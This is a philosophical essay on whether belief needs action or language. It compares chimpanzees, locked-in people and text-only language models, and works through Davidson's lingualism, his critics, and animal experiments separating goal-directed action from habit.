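# Can language without action ground belief? Animals, people who cannot move, and language models

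## The question and the four kinds of case

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word "belief" for the attitude of regarding something as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025, *Belief*). A belief in this sense need not involve faith, doubt or conscious reflection. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Belief*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006, last revised 2023), gives everyday examples, such as believing that a coffee mug is on the desk. What a person believes is a proposition, something that can be true or false, so philosophers class belief with hoping, fearing and wanting as a "propositional attitude", a mental state directed at a proposition.

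Take the belief that the food is in the left box. A chimpanzee that watched someone put a piece of apple there reaches for the left box. A user tells a chatbot that she has just put an apple in the left of two boxes and asks where the food is, and the chatbot replies, "The food is in the left box." A person with complete locked-in syndrome, who is awake and thinking but cannot voluntarily move any muscle, saw the apple go in and can only think that it is there. An ordinary adult can both say where the food is and reach for it. Most people would credit the adult, the locked-in person and the chimpanzee with the belief, but they disagree about the chatbot.

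The chimpanzee case is a real one, from *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025). The researchers hid food from chimpanzees, gave them evidence about where it was, and took each animal's choice of location to show what it believed. According to ScienceAlert, the food was a piece of apple in a box, and the chimpanzees lived at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda.

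| | Acting now | Not acting now |
|---|---|---|
| **Has language** | An adult who says "the left box" and reaches for it | A locked-in person who thinks it; a text-only chatbot that produces the sentence |
| **Has no language** | A chimpanzee that reaches for the left box | The same chimpanzee asleep, an hour after it saw the apple go in |

In this table, "acting" means doing something for a reason, other than speaking or writing. Whether producing a sentence is also a kind of acting is a separate dispute. The table includes the sleeping chimpanzee because people do not usually suppose that beliefs disappear during sleep. Philosophers distinguish an occurrent belief, which is before the mind at the moment, from a standing belief, which a creature can have while it thinks of something else or of nothing. Schwitzgebel compares a standing belief with the fact that somebody runs a six-minute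 mile, which can be true of her while she sleeps.

The locked-in person and the chatbot belong to the same kind of case, since both have language in some sense and neither can reach for things. Yet hardly anyone doubts that the person has beliefs. So language without action can't be the only reason to doubt that the chatbot does.

### What belief consists in, and what shows that it is there

Arguments about these cases tend to confuse two questions. The first is what has to be true of the chimpanzee for it to believe that the food is on the left. Philosophers call this the ground of the belief. The second is what evidence an onlooker could use to tell whether the chimpanzee has that belief.

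Fever is good evidence of flu, but flu is a viral infection, and someone can have the infection without a fever. By contrast, storing data and returning it on request is what makes something a hard drive. Schwitzgebel uses hard drives to explain the view that mental states are defined by what they do. A hard drive could be plastic or steel and could use magnetic tape or lasers, but it counts as a hard drive because of how it interacts with a computer. Is reaching for the left box related to the belief as fever is to flu, or as storing data is to being a hard drive? In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that an overall disposition to act as though something is so may be the same thing as believing it, or may be merely an outward sign of the belief.

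If action is only a sign of belief, someone who does nothing can still have beliefs, but observers have less evidence of them. Schwitzgebel mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps the opinion private. If belief consists in action, a creature that could never act in any way could have no beliefs, and a better test would not reveal any.

A reach is also ambiguous evidence. A chimpanzee that saw which of two cups got the food and one that is guessing will both pick a cup, and their choices may look the same. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, distinguished the two cases by offering the animals a smaller but certain reward after they had chosen. The chimpanzees were more likely to take it when they had not been able to see the food go in. This result does not settle whether the difference between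 knowing and guessing chimpanzees lies in an inner state that produces the behaviour or is just the wider pattern of behaviour, including the willingness to trade, because both views predict it.

The same care applies to sentences. When an adult says that the food is in the left box, that is good evidence that they believe it, because adults mostly say what they believe. The same words are weaker evidence of belief when they come from a system trained to produce plausible text, at least until we know more about how the system produced them.

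### Three theories of belief

Philosophers who disagree about the ground of belief mostly fall into three camps, which ask different things of action.

Representationalists hold that to believe the food is in the left box is to have an internal state that represents the food as being there and plays a certain role in reasoning and choice. Schwitzgebel judges that most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view. The role matters as much as the state. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and steer them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. The representationalist Fred Dretske was willing to say that such a magnet represents the direction of safer water, but he did not count the bacterium as a believer, because it lacks an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide its behavior.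 Representationalists therefore require only a fairly indirect link between belief and action. The state must be ready for use in working out how to get what the creature wants, but it can be ready even if no movement ever follows.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe the food is on the left is to be disposed to act, think and react as if it were: to reach left when hungry, to answer "left" if one can talk, to show surprise at an empty box. Dispositions can go unexercised, as salt is soluble even while it is dry. Older versions of the theory listed only outward behaviour. But a chimpanzee that isn't hungry won't reach, whatever it believes, so we can't specify the behaviour that goes with a belief without mentioning desires and other beliefs. And a recently paralysed person keeps her beliefs though the behaviour stops. Most later dispositionalists accept that the list has to mention other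 mental states, and they add private reactions, such as feeling surprise or silently drawing a conclusion, so their theories depend much less on movement.

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best rational interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a definition on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This theory depends on behaviour more than the others do, since there is nothing else to interpret, and the behaviour has to be rich enough to make interpretation worthwhile. Otherwise the theory attributes beliefs to too many things. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the worry that some versions would attribute beliefs to thermometers, which is one reason to say that being interpretable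 is enough only under certain background conditions. It still defends the conclusion that every viable interpretationist theory attributes beliefs to language agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks.

Interpretationists and representationalists can therefore read the same finding differently. Smolin and Wilder gave language models cases to judge, for example whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. They put 16 differently worded requests to each model about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. From a model's answers to one group of requests they inferred a single number per case, its supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict its answers to the other group. For the most capable models, the predictions put the actual answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared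 with 50 per cent for guessing. An interpretationist can take this as a large part of what having a belief is. A representationalist would take it as a clue that some internal state may be producing the answers, and would look for that state next. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether interpretationism is correct and claim only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what such models do, which seems to match what the experiment shows.

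### What a text-only language model is

A text-only language model takes in text and produces text, and has no tools. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two phases of training. In the first, developers give the model the opening of an existing text, compare its predictions with the token that actually followed, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. After enough text, a model given "She put the apple in the left-hand" will rate "box" as much more likely than "Tuesday". The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at conversation. So in the second phase,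 people or other AI systems rate its responses, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind that got high ratings.

One common doubt arises because the first phase rewards the model only for predicting what comes next in writing about boxes or apples, not for being right about them. The doubt is reasonable but not conclusive, because keeping track of where the apple is may be an efficient way to predict the next word in a story about it. Goldstein and Levinstein make this reply and cite experiments on models' internal workings which they think show that models do something like this.

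A tool-using agent is a language model inside software that carries out its commands, such as opening a web page, editing a file or running a program, and returns the results to it. An agent working on code can split the task into parts, write some code, run a test, read that the test failed and try another approach. Suppose the task is to find a file that is in one of two folders. A text-only model can only produce the sentence that the file is in the left-hand folder, whereas an agent can open that folder and, if it is empty, receive that result as new text. The underlying model may be the same in both cases, with only the surrounding software different, which is one reason to be careful with claims about what "language models" can or cannot do.

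### The tempting argument

With these pieces in place, an argument against belief in text-only models almost writes itself:

1. Chimpanzees have beliefs, and they have no language.
2. Chimpanzees earn the credit for their beliefs by acting.
3. Text-only language models do not act.
4. So text-only language models have no beliefs.

People have challenged the premises. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that belief requires language, which would make the opening claim about chimpanzees false. Goldstein and Levinstein think that text offers a rich enough range of things to do. They imagine a human being who lives entirely in text and see no barrier to that person having beliefs. But even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow.

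The chimpanzees show at most that acting appropriately is sufficient for belief, not that it is necessary. Similarly, if chimpanzees believe things without language, then language is not necessary for belief, but it may still be sufficient. If either acting appropriately or using language appropriately were enough for belief, chimpanzees would qualify by reaching, and a chatbot might qualify by its sentences. All three premises would then be true, and the conclusion could still be false.

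The phrase "earn the credit" also blurs the distinction between ground and evidence. If it means only that reaching is how people can tell that a belief is present, then one kind of evidence is missing for both a text-only model and the locked-in person. If the argument showed that the model has no beliefs, it would also show that she has none.

The obvious way to repair the argument is to add the premise that nothing has beliefs unless it acts. The conclusion then follows from that premise and the claim that text-only models do not act. But the argument no longer uses the chimpanzee case, which does not support the new premise either.

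An argument from animals to language models needs a different premise, that belief consists in the same thing wherever it occurs. If it does, and a chimpanzee's belief consists in acting, then everyone's belief consists in acting and the text-only model has none. This uniformity is somewhat plausible. When a chimpanzee and an adult both take the food to be in the left box, it would be odd if they had only the word "belief" in common. But the argument also requires that the chimpanzee's belief consist in what it does, which representationalists deny. They can agree that belief is the same kind of thing in apes and people, hold that it is an internal state with a certain function, and conclude that we have to look inside a chatbot to find out whether it has beliefs.

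Either repair also needs an account of how much action belief requires. Requiring action at this moment is too strong, because it would deny belief to the sleeping chimpanzee and the locked-in person. A more plausible requirement is that the believer would act on the belief if it were able to and wanted something. The locked-in person meets this requirement, since she would reach for the left box if her paralysis lifted and she was hungry. But under this weaker requirement, the sceptic can no longer rule out belief in text-only models just by pointing out that they do not act. The sceptic has to show that the model contains nothing that would guide action if someone connected it to tools or a robot arm, and engineers have already connected language models to both. Some philosophers think even the weaker requirement is too strong, and they imagine thinkers who could not act under any circumstances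 but still seem to believe things.

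## Davidson's argument that belief requires language

In *Thought and talk* (1975) and again in *Rational Animals* (1982), Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language, such as a chimpanzee, has no beliefs. He thought such a creature could still tell colours and shapes apart, learn from experience and respond sensibly to new things. He also denied that it could have any other propositional attitudes, such as wanting, fearing or hoping for something, because he thought these require beliefs.

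Davidson claimed that a creature has no thoughts until it can express many of them and, above all, interpret what others say. He did not claim that every thought needs a sentence to express it, or that thinking is silent talking. On his view, an adult who sits in silence all day still has beliefs, but a week-old baby does not have any yet. He also thought that only humans have anything enough like a language, so in practice he denied thought to every other species, though he added that this was no reason to treat them less kindly.

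### The dog and the oak tree

Davidson took his test case from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right. The example helps his case because the cat is not in the oak, so it is natural to explain the barking by what the dog mistakenly thinks.

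Davidson pointed out that this oak happens to be the oldest tree nearby, and asked whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree around, or the tree it climbed the last time the dog chased it. He found it hard to make sense of these questions, though they make sense when asked about people. Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero and may not believe that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. Philosophers call belief reports opaque because replacing a name in a true report with another name for the same thing can make the report false. If nothing about the dog makes one description of the tree right and another wrong, then perhaps "thinks" does not mean the same thing when we say it of dogs as when we say it of people.

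One way to avoid this problem is to report the belief without choosing a description, by saying that the oak is the tree the dog thinks the cat went up. Davidson replied that the reporter then needs no description, but the dog must still pick out the tree somehow, and he asked how.

Some of his questions do have answers, though. A dog presumably has no idea how old trees are, so it does not think that the cat went up the oldest one. A three-year-old who sees her mother drive off thinks that Mummy has gone, not that the best tax lawyer in town has gone, even if her mother is that lawyer. Nobody concludes from this that the child has no beliefs. We can also use behaviour to choose between some descriptions. To find out whether the dog tracks the tree by position or by smell, someone could rub the cat's blanket on a different trunk and see where the dog goes. No such test will yield a description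 that exactly matches the English words "that oak tree", but that shows only that the dog thinks about the tree differently from us.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), also objects to the logic. The premises that propositional attitudes are opaque and that language is opaque don't imply that propositional attitudes need language, unless only language is opaque. And even if thoughts must have a language-like form, the language could be internal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinkers have a "language of thought" which they need not be able to speak, and on that view a dog could have one.

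A defender of Davidson can say that this makes his argument more ambitious than it was. Couto (2022) quotes a passage from the 1975 essay in which Davidson said that the considerations about dogs "do not constitute an argument" and showed at most that, without speech, we lack the evidence for the fine distinctions we usually make between thoughts. That much weaker claim is hard to dispute.

Stephen Stich worried about the same gap in *Do animals have beliefs?* (1979). We explain what dogs do by their beliefs, and these explanations work well enough that giving them up would be odd. But any sentence we use to say what a dog believes brings in concepts the dog doesn't share, and it is strange to insist that the dog has a belief when nobody can say what it believes. Stich's answer, which he credited to his young son and which Couto quotes, was that "a little bit they do" and a little bit they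 don't.

The worry is real, but it may arise partly because English is a language for describing what people think. The dog's state is correct if the cat is up that tree and incorrect if it isn't, so it already has content that can be true or false, even if no English sentence captures that content exactly. A Davidsonian will answer that a missile can also miss its target, and nobody thinks the missile had a false belief. Anyone who thinks the dog has a belief therefore still has to say what the dog has that the missile lacks.

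### One belief needs many

Davidson thought the dog could not believe that something is a tree unless it also had many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No fixed list of beliefs determines who has the concept of a tree, but without enough of them there is no reason to say that the dog's belief is about trees. The same goes for hoping or fearing that the cat went up the tree. Beliefs also have logical relations to one another, so a creature with any beliefs must have a largely coherent set of them. This view, called holism, led Davidson to say that there is a dramatic difference between having some propositional attitudes and having none, although he allowed for borderline cases.

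Much of this is right. If someone calls an object a tree but expects it to purr and drink milk, we should doubt that he means what we mean by "tree". By the same reasoning, the dog lacks our concept of a tree. But it may still have a smaller set of connected beliefs, for example that things like this stay where they are, that cats go up them, and that dogs can't follow. Davidson answered that whichever belief we start from, we soon reach others that nobody knows how to test for in a dog, and that without them, attributing the first belief looks doubtful. We could say the same of a toddler, who knows that leaves fall off trees but has no view about whether trees need water. Nobody can say how many beliefs about trees are enough, so holism can't show that the dog has too few.

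In *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), Glock defends a position between lingualism, the view that animals without language have no thoughts, and mentalism, the view that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He holds that animals can have simple thoughts. He thinks we can learn a good deal from the arguments from description and holism about how far thought depends on language, but that neither argument rules out simple thoughts. He concedes to Davidson that even a modest report of what an animal thinks is slightly out of place, because the words we use for thinking have connections that go beyond anything the animal does.

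A strict Davidsonian would object that Glock takes only a few parts of a set that comes only as a whole. That would be a good reply if Davidson had shown how large the set must be, but he did not claim to have done so. He thought the arguments so far suggested only that there probably can't be much thought without language, which is compatible with Glock's position.

### Why a believer might need the concept of belief

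Davidson himself raised an obvious objection. We explain and predict what wordless animals do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. This works for dogs and frogs much as it does for people, and we have no practical alternative. Davidson agreed that this justifies using the method, but he argued that a justified attribution can still be false. He imagined an observer who knows nothing of engineering and sees a heat-seeking missile turn towards an aeroplane. The observer may have no better explanation than that the missile wants to destroy the plane and believes that turning will help. The observer would be justified in saying so but wrong. The better explanation is that people with those desires and beliefs built the missile.

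This doesn't carry over very well to dogs, since they weren't built by engineers with beliefs about cats. Davidson saw the difference, and also granted that animals behave in far more varied ways than missiles. Roskies adds that Davidson was an interpretationist, and much animal behaviour can be interpreted as rational, so his own theory seems to support attributing beliefs to dogs. Davidson therefore needed a separate reason for giving language a special place, and he said he had to identify something that thought requires and that only language supplies.

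Davidson argued that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and must have language to have that concept. The first claim is the surprising one. For Davidson, a creature that can't have beliefs about beliefs has no beliefs at all. Malcolm had made the milder claim that a dog can believe the cat went up the tree but can't be aware that it believes this.

He supported the claim with an example about surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. To be surprised, he must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, not just stop believing there was a coin. That means coming to think that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson then claimed that nobody could have the general stock of beliefs that any one belief requires without being open to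 surprises of this sort. He concluded that every believer has the concept of belief, which is the concept of a state that can be true or false, and with it the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

Murphy, in the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, illustrates the idea with the hammer orchid, part of which looks like a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it. A man who similarly mistook a plant for a woman could discover his mistake. On this account, the wasp makes no mistake and has no belief.

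It is less clear that every believer must be like the man and not like something in between. Davidson's own description of the coin case includes a stage at which one belief has replaced another without anyone comparing the two. Why couldn't there be a creature whose beliefs always change in this way? It would believe the food is on the left, look, and then believe it is on the right, without ever thinking about having been wrong. In *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, Pompe-Alama asks why having a belief should require the concept of belief, even if recognising that one has a belief seems to. Roskies adds that thinking about one's beliefs seems to presuppose being able to have them, so plain belief should come first.

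Davidson can resist the last point by saying that the two abilities arrive together, as he thought the attitudes generally do. His best answer to the others is that he needs some way to tell belief from mere reaction, and the missile shows that being able to go wrong isn't enough for belief. But there are other ways to draw that line. For instance, the conditions Dretske used to exclude bacteria also exclude the missile, and they may count the dog as a believer. Davidson said that no amount of discriminating, learning and generalising shows that a creature grasps the difference between what it believes and what is so. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that a believer has to grasp that difference.

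Fellows, in *Animal Belief* (2000), found Davidson's argument inadequate and tried to repair it. He holds that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. If the dog finally notices that there is no cat in the oak, either the cat has left and the world has changed, or the cat was never there and the dog was wrong. To distinguish these cases, Fellows argues, a creature must be able to fix its beliefs and to think about what would have been the case if things had been different, and he thinks both abilities need language.

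In *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002), Beisecker calls Davidson's defence of his premises "overly compressed and unconvincing", thinks that Fellows does not rescue them, and doubts the strategy of attaching special significance to the concept of belief. One can also doubt that the distinction needs words. Sniffing around the oak for a trail leading away makes sense for a dog if the cat has left, while running back to where it lost sight of the cat makes sense if the dog went to the wrong tree. Experiments could test whether any dog does each of these on the right occasions. If one did, Fellows would have to say why this is not enough. He would probably answer that the dog isn't thinking about its beliefs, but that answer would rely on the requirement he set out to defend.

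### Surprise without words

Davidson tied the concept of belief to surprise, so his critics can look for surprise in creatures that don't speak, as Roskies does. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants saw either one toy or two, and they looked longer when there was only one. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected events. If longer looking shows surprise, and surprise shows that a creature has the concept of belief, then infants have the concept more than a year before they talk.

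Davidson distinguished being surprised from being startled, which takes no beliefs, so he could have replied that the infants' long looks might show only that something didn't match. Roskies says that the infants must store an expectation, compare it with what they see and give priority to what they see, and that this is in essence what it takes to recognise that beliefs can differ from how the world is. But a supermarket self-checkout does something similar. It stores the expected weight of the shopping, compares this with the reading on the scale and stops when the two differ, yet nobody thinks that it has the concept of a belief or any idea of reality.

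The looking times don't refute Davidson directly, but they make surprise much less useful to him. If a mismatch can produce the outward signs of surprise without any thought about one's own beliefs, observers can't use those signs to tell who has the concept of belief. Couto notes that Davidson seems to have dropped surprise from later papers and relied on the concept of belief alone.

Davidson discussed Donald Weiss's imaginary case of Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth, has no language and never meets another creature. Arthur heats a piece of metal and fails to hammer it flat. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, then he has beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs, but he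 complained that Weiss's description begs the question. Since Arthur has never communicated with anyone, Davidson has to say that he is not surprised and was not working anything out, which many readers will find harder to accept than any premise in the argument.

### Three meanings of "concept of belief"

Roskies's main objection is that Davidson needs "concept of belief" to mean different things at different points. She distinguishes three meanings and asks whether having beliefs requires a concept of belief in each sense, and whether having that concept requires language.

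| What the creature must grasp | Does having beliefs take it? | Does it take language? |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust:** others can have false beliefs, and why they come to have them | No. Children of two and three tell us what they think, and most psychologists hold that they lack this concept until about four | Disputed. Some experiments suggest that infants have it before they speak |
| **Intermediate:** others have mental states such as seeing, knowing or believing | Davidson gives no argument that it does | Not for seeing and knowing, which chimpanzees seem to keep track of. For believing, the evidence is unsettled |
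| **Deflationary:** the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Plausibly | No, if infants' and monkeys' reactions to the unexpected count |

Davidson claims that every believer has the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. Both claims look true only if "concept of belief" has a deflationary meaning in the first and a robust meaning in the second. But then the claims are about two different concepts, so they don't show that belief requires language.

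A Davidsonian could reply that the table omits what Davidson meant, which is the thought "I was wrong". This thought takes more than registering a mismatch but less than a full theory of other people's minds. Couto's account suggests this reading, since she thinks the concept matters because it separates acting for a reason from merely responding in a regular way. This is probably the fairest reading, but a difficulty remains. The more we put into the concept, the more plausible it is that having it requires language, and the less plausible it is that nobody can believe the food is on the left without it. Davidson would need an argument that a single concept both requires language and is necessary for belief, and neither essay contains one.

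### Triangulation

Davidson's claim that the concept of belief requires language rests on his view that the idea of objective truth comes from communication. To understand a speaker, a hearer must be able to think about the same things, even when the two disagree. If one person says that the coin is in the drawer and another says that it isn't, they are answering the same question about a shared world, and that world makes one of them wrong.

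Davidson supported this with an analogy. A man who can't move from one spot can tell the direction of a distant object but not how far away it is. If he can walk a little way and take a second sighting, he can work out the distance. Davidson suggested that a creature on its own is like the man who can't move, because it reacts to things but can't separate how they are from how it reacts to them. Another creature that reacts to the same thing, and communicates with the first, provides the second sighting. He called this triangulation.

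Murphy illustrates the argument with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion and learn to respond to each other's screams as they would to the lion. One day, in poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a mistaken response. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but could never realise that it was a mistake.

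The illustration also shows what is wrong with the argument, because these monkeys don't have a language. Roskies objects that triangulation doesn't require speech rather than some other kind of joint activity or communication. Wild vervet monkeys may be a real example. Young vervets often give the wrong alarm call, and on one interpretation the adults correct them. In a later essay that Couto quotes, Davidson replied to such cases that correcting behaviour does not teach anyone that the behaviour is incorrect. He compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The comparison is a fair warning against reading too much into correction, but parents correct children's speech too, so Davidson still has to explain what speech adds.

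Roskies also argues that triangulation cannot explain how a creature learns that there is an outside world, because the creature must already see the other creature as part of that world. Davidson has a better reply to this objection. In a passage on language learning that Couto quotes, he says that the relations between teacher, learner and object are at first only causal. The learner must respond to the teacher but need not think of her as a separate being, and thought develops from these responses.

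In that passage, Davidson also uses triangulation to settle what a thought is about. Many things cause a dog to bark at a cat, including the cat, the light it reflects and the stimulation of the dog's eyes. Davidson held that the relevant cause is the one that two creatures share. But action could partly settle this without a second creature. The dog chases the cat, goes round obstacles to reach it and stops when it has caught it, and it does none of this with the light.

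To complete his argument, Davidson needed to show that communication is the only way to acquire the contrast between belief and truth. He admitted that he did not know how to show this, and said only that he had no idea how else a creature could acquire it. Couto bases a charitable reading on such admissions, according to which Davidson never denied that animals think and argued only that without language we can never confirm that they do.

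This is hard to accept as an account of what Davidson wrote. His stated thesis was that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language, and he described wordless animals as creatures that "do not actually have propositional attitudes". It seems more accurate to say that he held the strong thesis and knew that he had not proved it. Couto discusses another problem with the sceptical version. If we can't confirm that animals have beliefs because several interpretations fit what they do, then we can't confirm that people have them either, since Davidson thought that several interpretations always fit what people say. She offers a reply on his behalf and grants that some readers will find it unconvincing.

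### Speaking requires belief

Davidson also holds that speech requires thought. According to *Thought and talk*, a person who says "The candle is out" must intend to utter words that are true just when a certain candle is out, and must believe that the sounds she is making are such words. Fluent speakers rarely dwell on these intentions and beliefs, but someone with no such thoughts would not be speaking at all. A parrot that squawks the same sentence without them has said nothing, even if the candle is out.

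Davidson thought that language and thought depend on each other, and that neither comes first. Suppose a stranger points at a rabbit and says "gavagai" to a traveller. To take the word to mean "rabbit", the traveller must assume that the stranger believes there is a rabbit there, but the word is also part of the evidence for that belief. Couto describes this interdependence as the central idea of Davidson's theory of interpretation.

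Davidson's argument creates a problem for anyone who hopes to infer belief from fluent sentences. If only believers can speak, we would have to know that something has beliefs before we could know that it was speaking and not just producing the right sounds. Davidson later discussed computers in an essay on Alan Turing's test.

Pompe-Alama gives the example of a neighbour who says that he is saving for a holiday and the next day walks into the casino where he usually loses money. Most of us would trust what he does over what he says. Couto retells an example of Davidson's in which we need words to understand an action. A person is pulling on both ends of a piece of string. She may be trying to move it in two directions at once, or testing which of her arms is stronger, and we don't know that she wants to break it until someone tells us. These examples show that we interpret people best when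 we have both their words and their actions. They are about evidence for belief, and neither shows that belief consists in words or in actions.

### What survives

The claim that language makes finer thoughts possible still holds. Murphy reports Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it but can't expect him to beat it tomorrow. Words, or something like them, seem to make such a thought possible. Roskies describes evidence of a similar effect in chimpanzees. Untrained animals failed to learn a task that required them to sort relations between objects, while chimpanzees that had learned symbols for "same" and "different" succeeded. The symbols fall far short of a language, which suggests that a creature can have some of the benefits of language without the rest.

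A weaker form of holism still holds. Nothing can have just one belief, so anyone who says that a dog believes the cat is up the tree has to say what else the dog believes. The claim that speaking requires beliefs and intentions also largely stands, at least for speech in Davidson's demanding sense, and none of the critics discussed here disputes it directly.

Davidson did not establish that creatures without language have no beliefs. His argument depends on there being a concept that every believer must have and only speakers can have, and he did not show that there is one. His conclusion could still be true. Roskies accepts that refuting his arguments does not prove that animals have beliefs, and that the positive case has to come from work on what animals can do.

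## What animals and infants show without words

A rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. It may press because it believes pressing brings pellets and it wants one. Or earlier pellets may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that seeing the lever now triggers the press whether or not the rat wants a pellet. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a goal-directed action as one performed with a representation of the goal in memory, and a habit as one performed without it. The two can look the same, but only the goal-directed press is evidence that the rat believes something about the lever.

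In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for judging whether an animal acts from beliefs and desires. First, the act has to depend on what the animal believes it will bring about, so if pressing a lever stops producing food pellets, the animal should learn this and stop pressing. Second, the act has to depend on whether the animal wants the outcome, so it should press less once it no longer wants pellets. They argued that nobody should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires without experimental evidence of this kind, and they defended this view against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995).

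Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the first criterion. Wayne Hershberger put hungry chicks in front of a food bowl that moved away when they ran towards it and came closer when they backed off. The chicks kept running after it and got the food only about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that food followed. Experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, but then the signal led to food again and it went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

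Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that occasional success might be enough to keep up an animal's belief that approaching food gets food. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't fit the pigeon, which returned to pecking just when not pecking had been getting it food. They also explained that artificial arrangements are needed to distinguish a chick that believes running towards food gets it from a chick with a blind urge to approach. In the wild, running towards food usually does get it, so both chicks would do the same thing.

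### Making a reward unattractive

The standard test of the second criterion is outcome devaluation. Christopher Adams and Dickinson carried out an early version in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981):

1. Hungry rats press a lever to earn one kind of pellet, say sugar. They also get a second kind, made of ordinary mixed food, whatever they do. Other rats work for the mixed pellets and get the sugar free.
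2. The experimenters take away the lever and make one of the two pellets unattractive. The rats eat it and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them sick. Some rats get sick after the pellet they used to work for, and others after the pellet they used to get free.
3. The lever comes back, but pressing it now produces nothing, and the experimenters count the presses.

The rats that had got sick after eating the kind of pellet they worked for pressed the lever less than the others. Both groups had been equally sick, so sickness alone doesn't explain the difference. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing brings this kind of pellet and that this kind of pellet is bad. A link between seeing the lever and pressing it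 contains nothing about pellets, so it gives no reason to expect a drop.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill of it. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes mice that pressed to get one flavour of a liquid food. They spent 45 minutes with that flavour before one test and with a different flavour before another. After limited training, they pressed less when they had just had the flavour they worked for.

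Longer training changes the result. In 1982 Adams reported that after devaluation, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less, while rats that had earned 500 went on pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that many later experiments found the same pattern. In a drug study, *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats whose food had been paired with sickness pressed the lever as often as before but went to the food tray less. Because these rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, the study is evidence against the idea that overtrained rats keep pressing because they still like the pellets.

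The change from action to habit is less regular than textbooks suggest. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training but not early or late. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking some, although individual animals varied. Researchers therefore have to test the animal to decide whether an act is a habit, because counting repetitions is not enough.

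An overtrained rat may still believe that pressing brings pellets. People who have changed a password often type the old one, though they know it won't work. So an act that fails the test is poor evidence of belief, but the animal may still have the belief. Heyes and Dickinson accept that their tests can miss beliefs and desires. They point out that a researcher might make rats thirsty, expect them to work harder for sugar solution, see no change and wrongly conclude that the rats were not acting on a desire. Rats do change what they do when they go from hungry to thirsty, but only if they have already tried the solution while thirsty. Until then they presumably don't know how good it is for thirst.

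The main argument against treating devaluation as evidence of belief is that association could explain the result. Perhaps pressing calls up an idea of the pellet, the idea calls up nausea, and nausea holds the rat back. On this account, one idea merely triggers another, and the rat doesn't believe that pressing causes pellets. This may well describe what happens in the rat's brain, but a representationalist could say that the link from pressing to pellets is what a simple belief consists of, because it carries information that can be wrong, comes from experience, and affects what the rat does in a way that depends on what the rat wants. The associative account would be a real alternative to belief if it predicted different behavior, but for this experiment it doesn't.

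A stronger doubt is that the rat may be unable to use the information for anything except pressing this lever. That would be a problem under Davidson's holism, which holds that a belief must connect with many others. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, replies that animals can have reasons for acting that are tied to particular contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". She agrees that the reasons must belong to some connected set and that the animal must be able to make mistakes, but she denies that it must be able to draw every inference a person could. This seems right for the rat, which has a belief about this lever, or something close to one, but probably understands little about levers in general.

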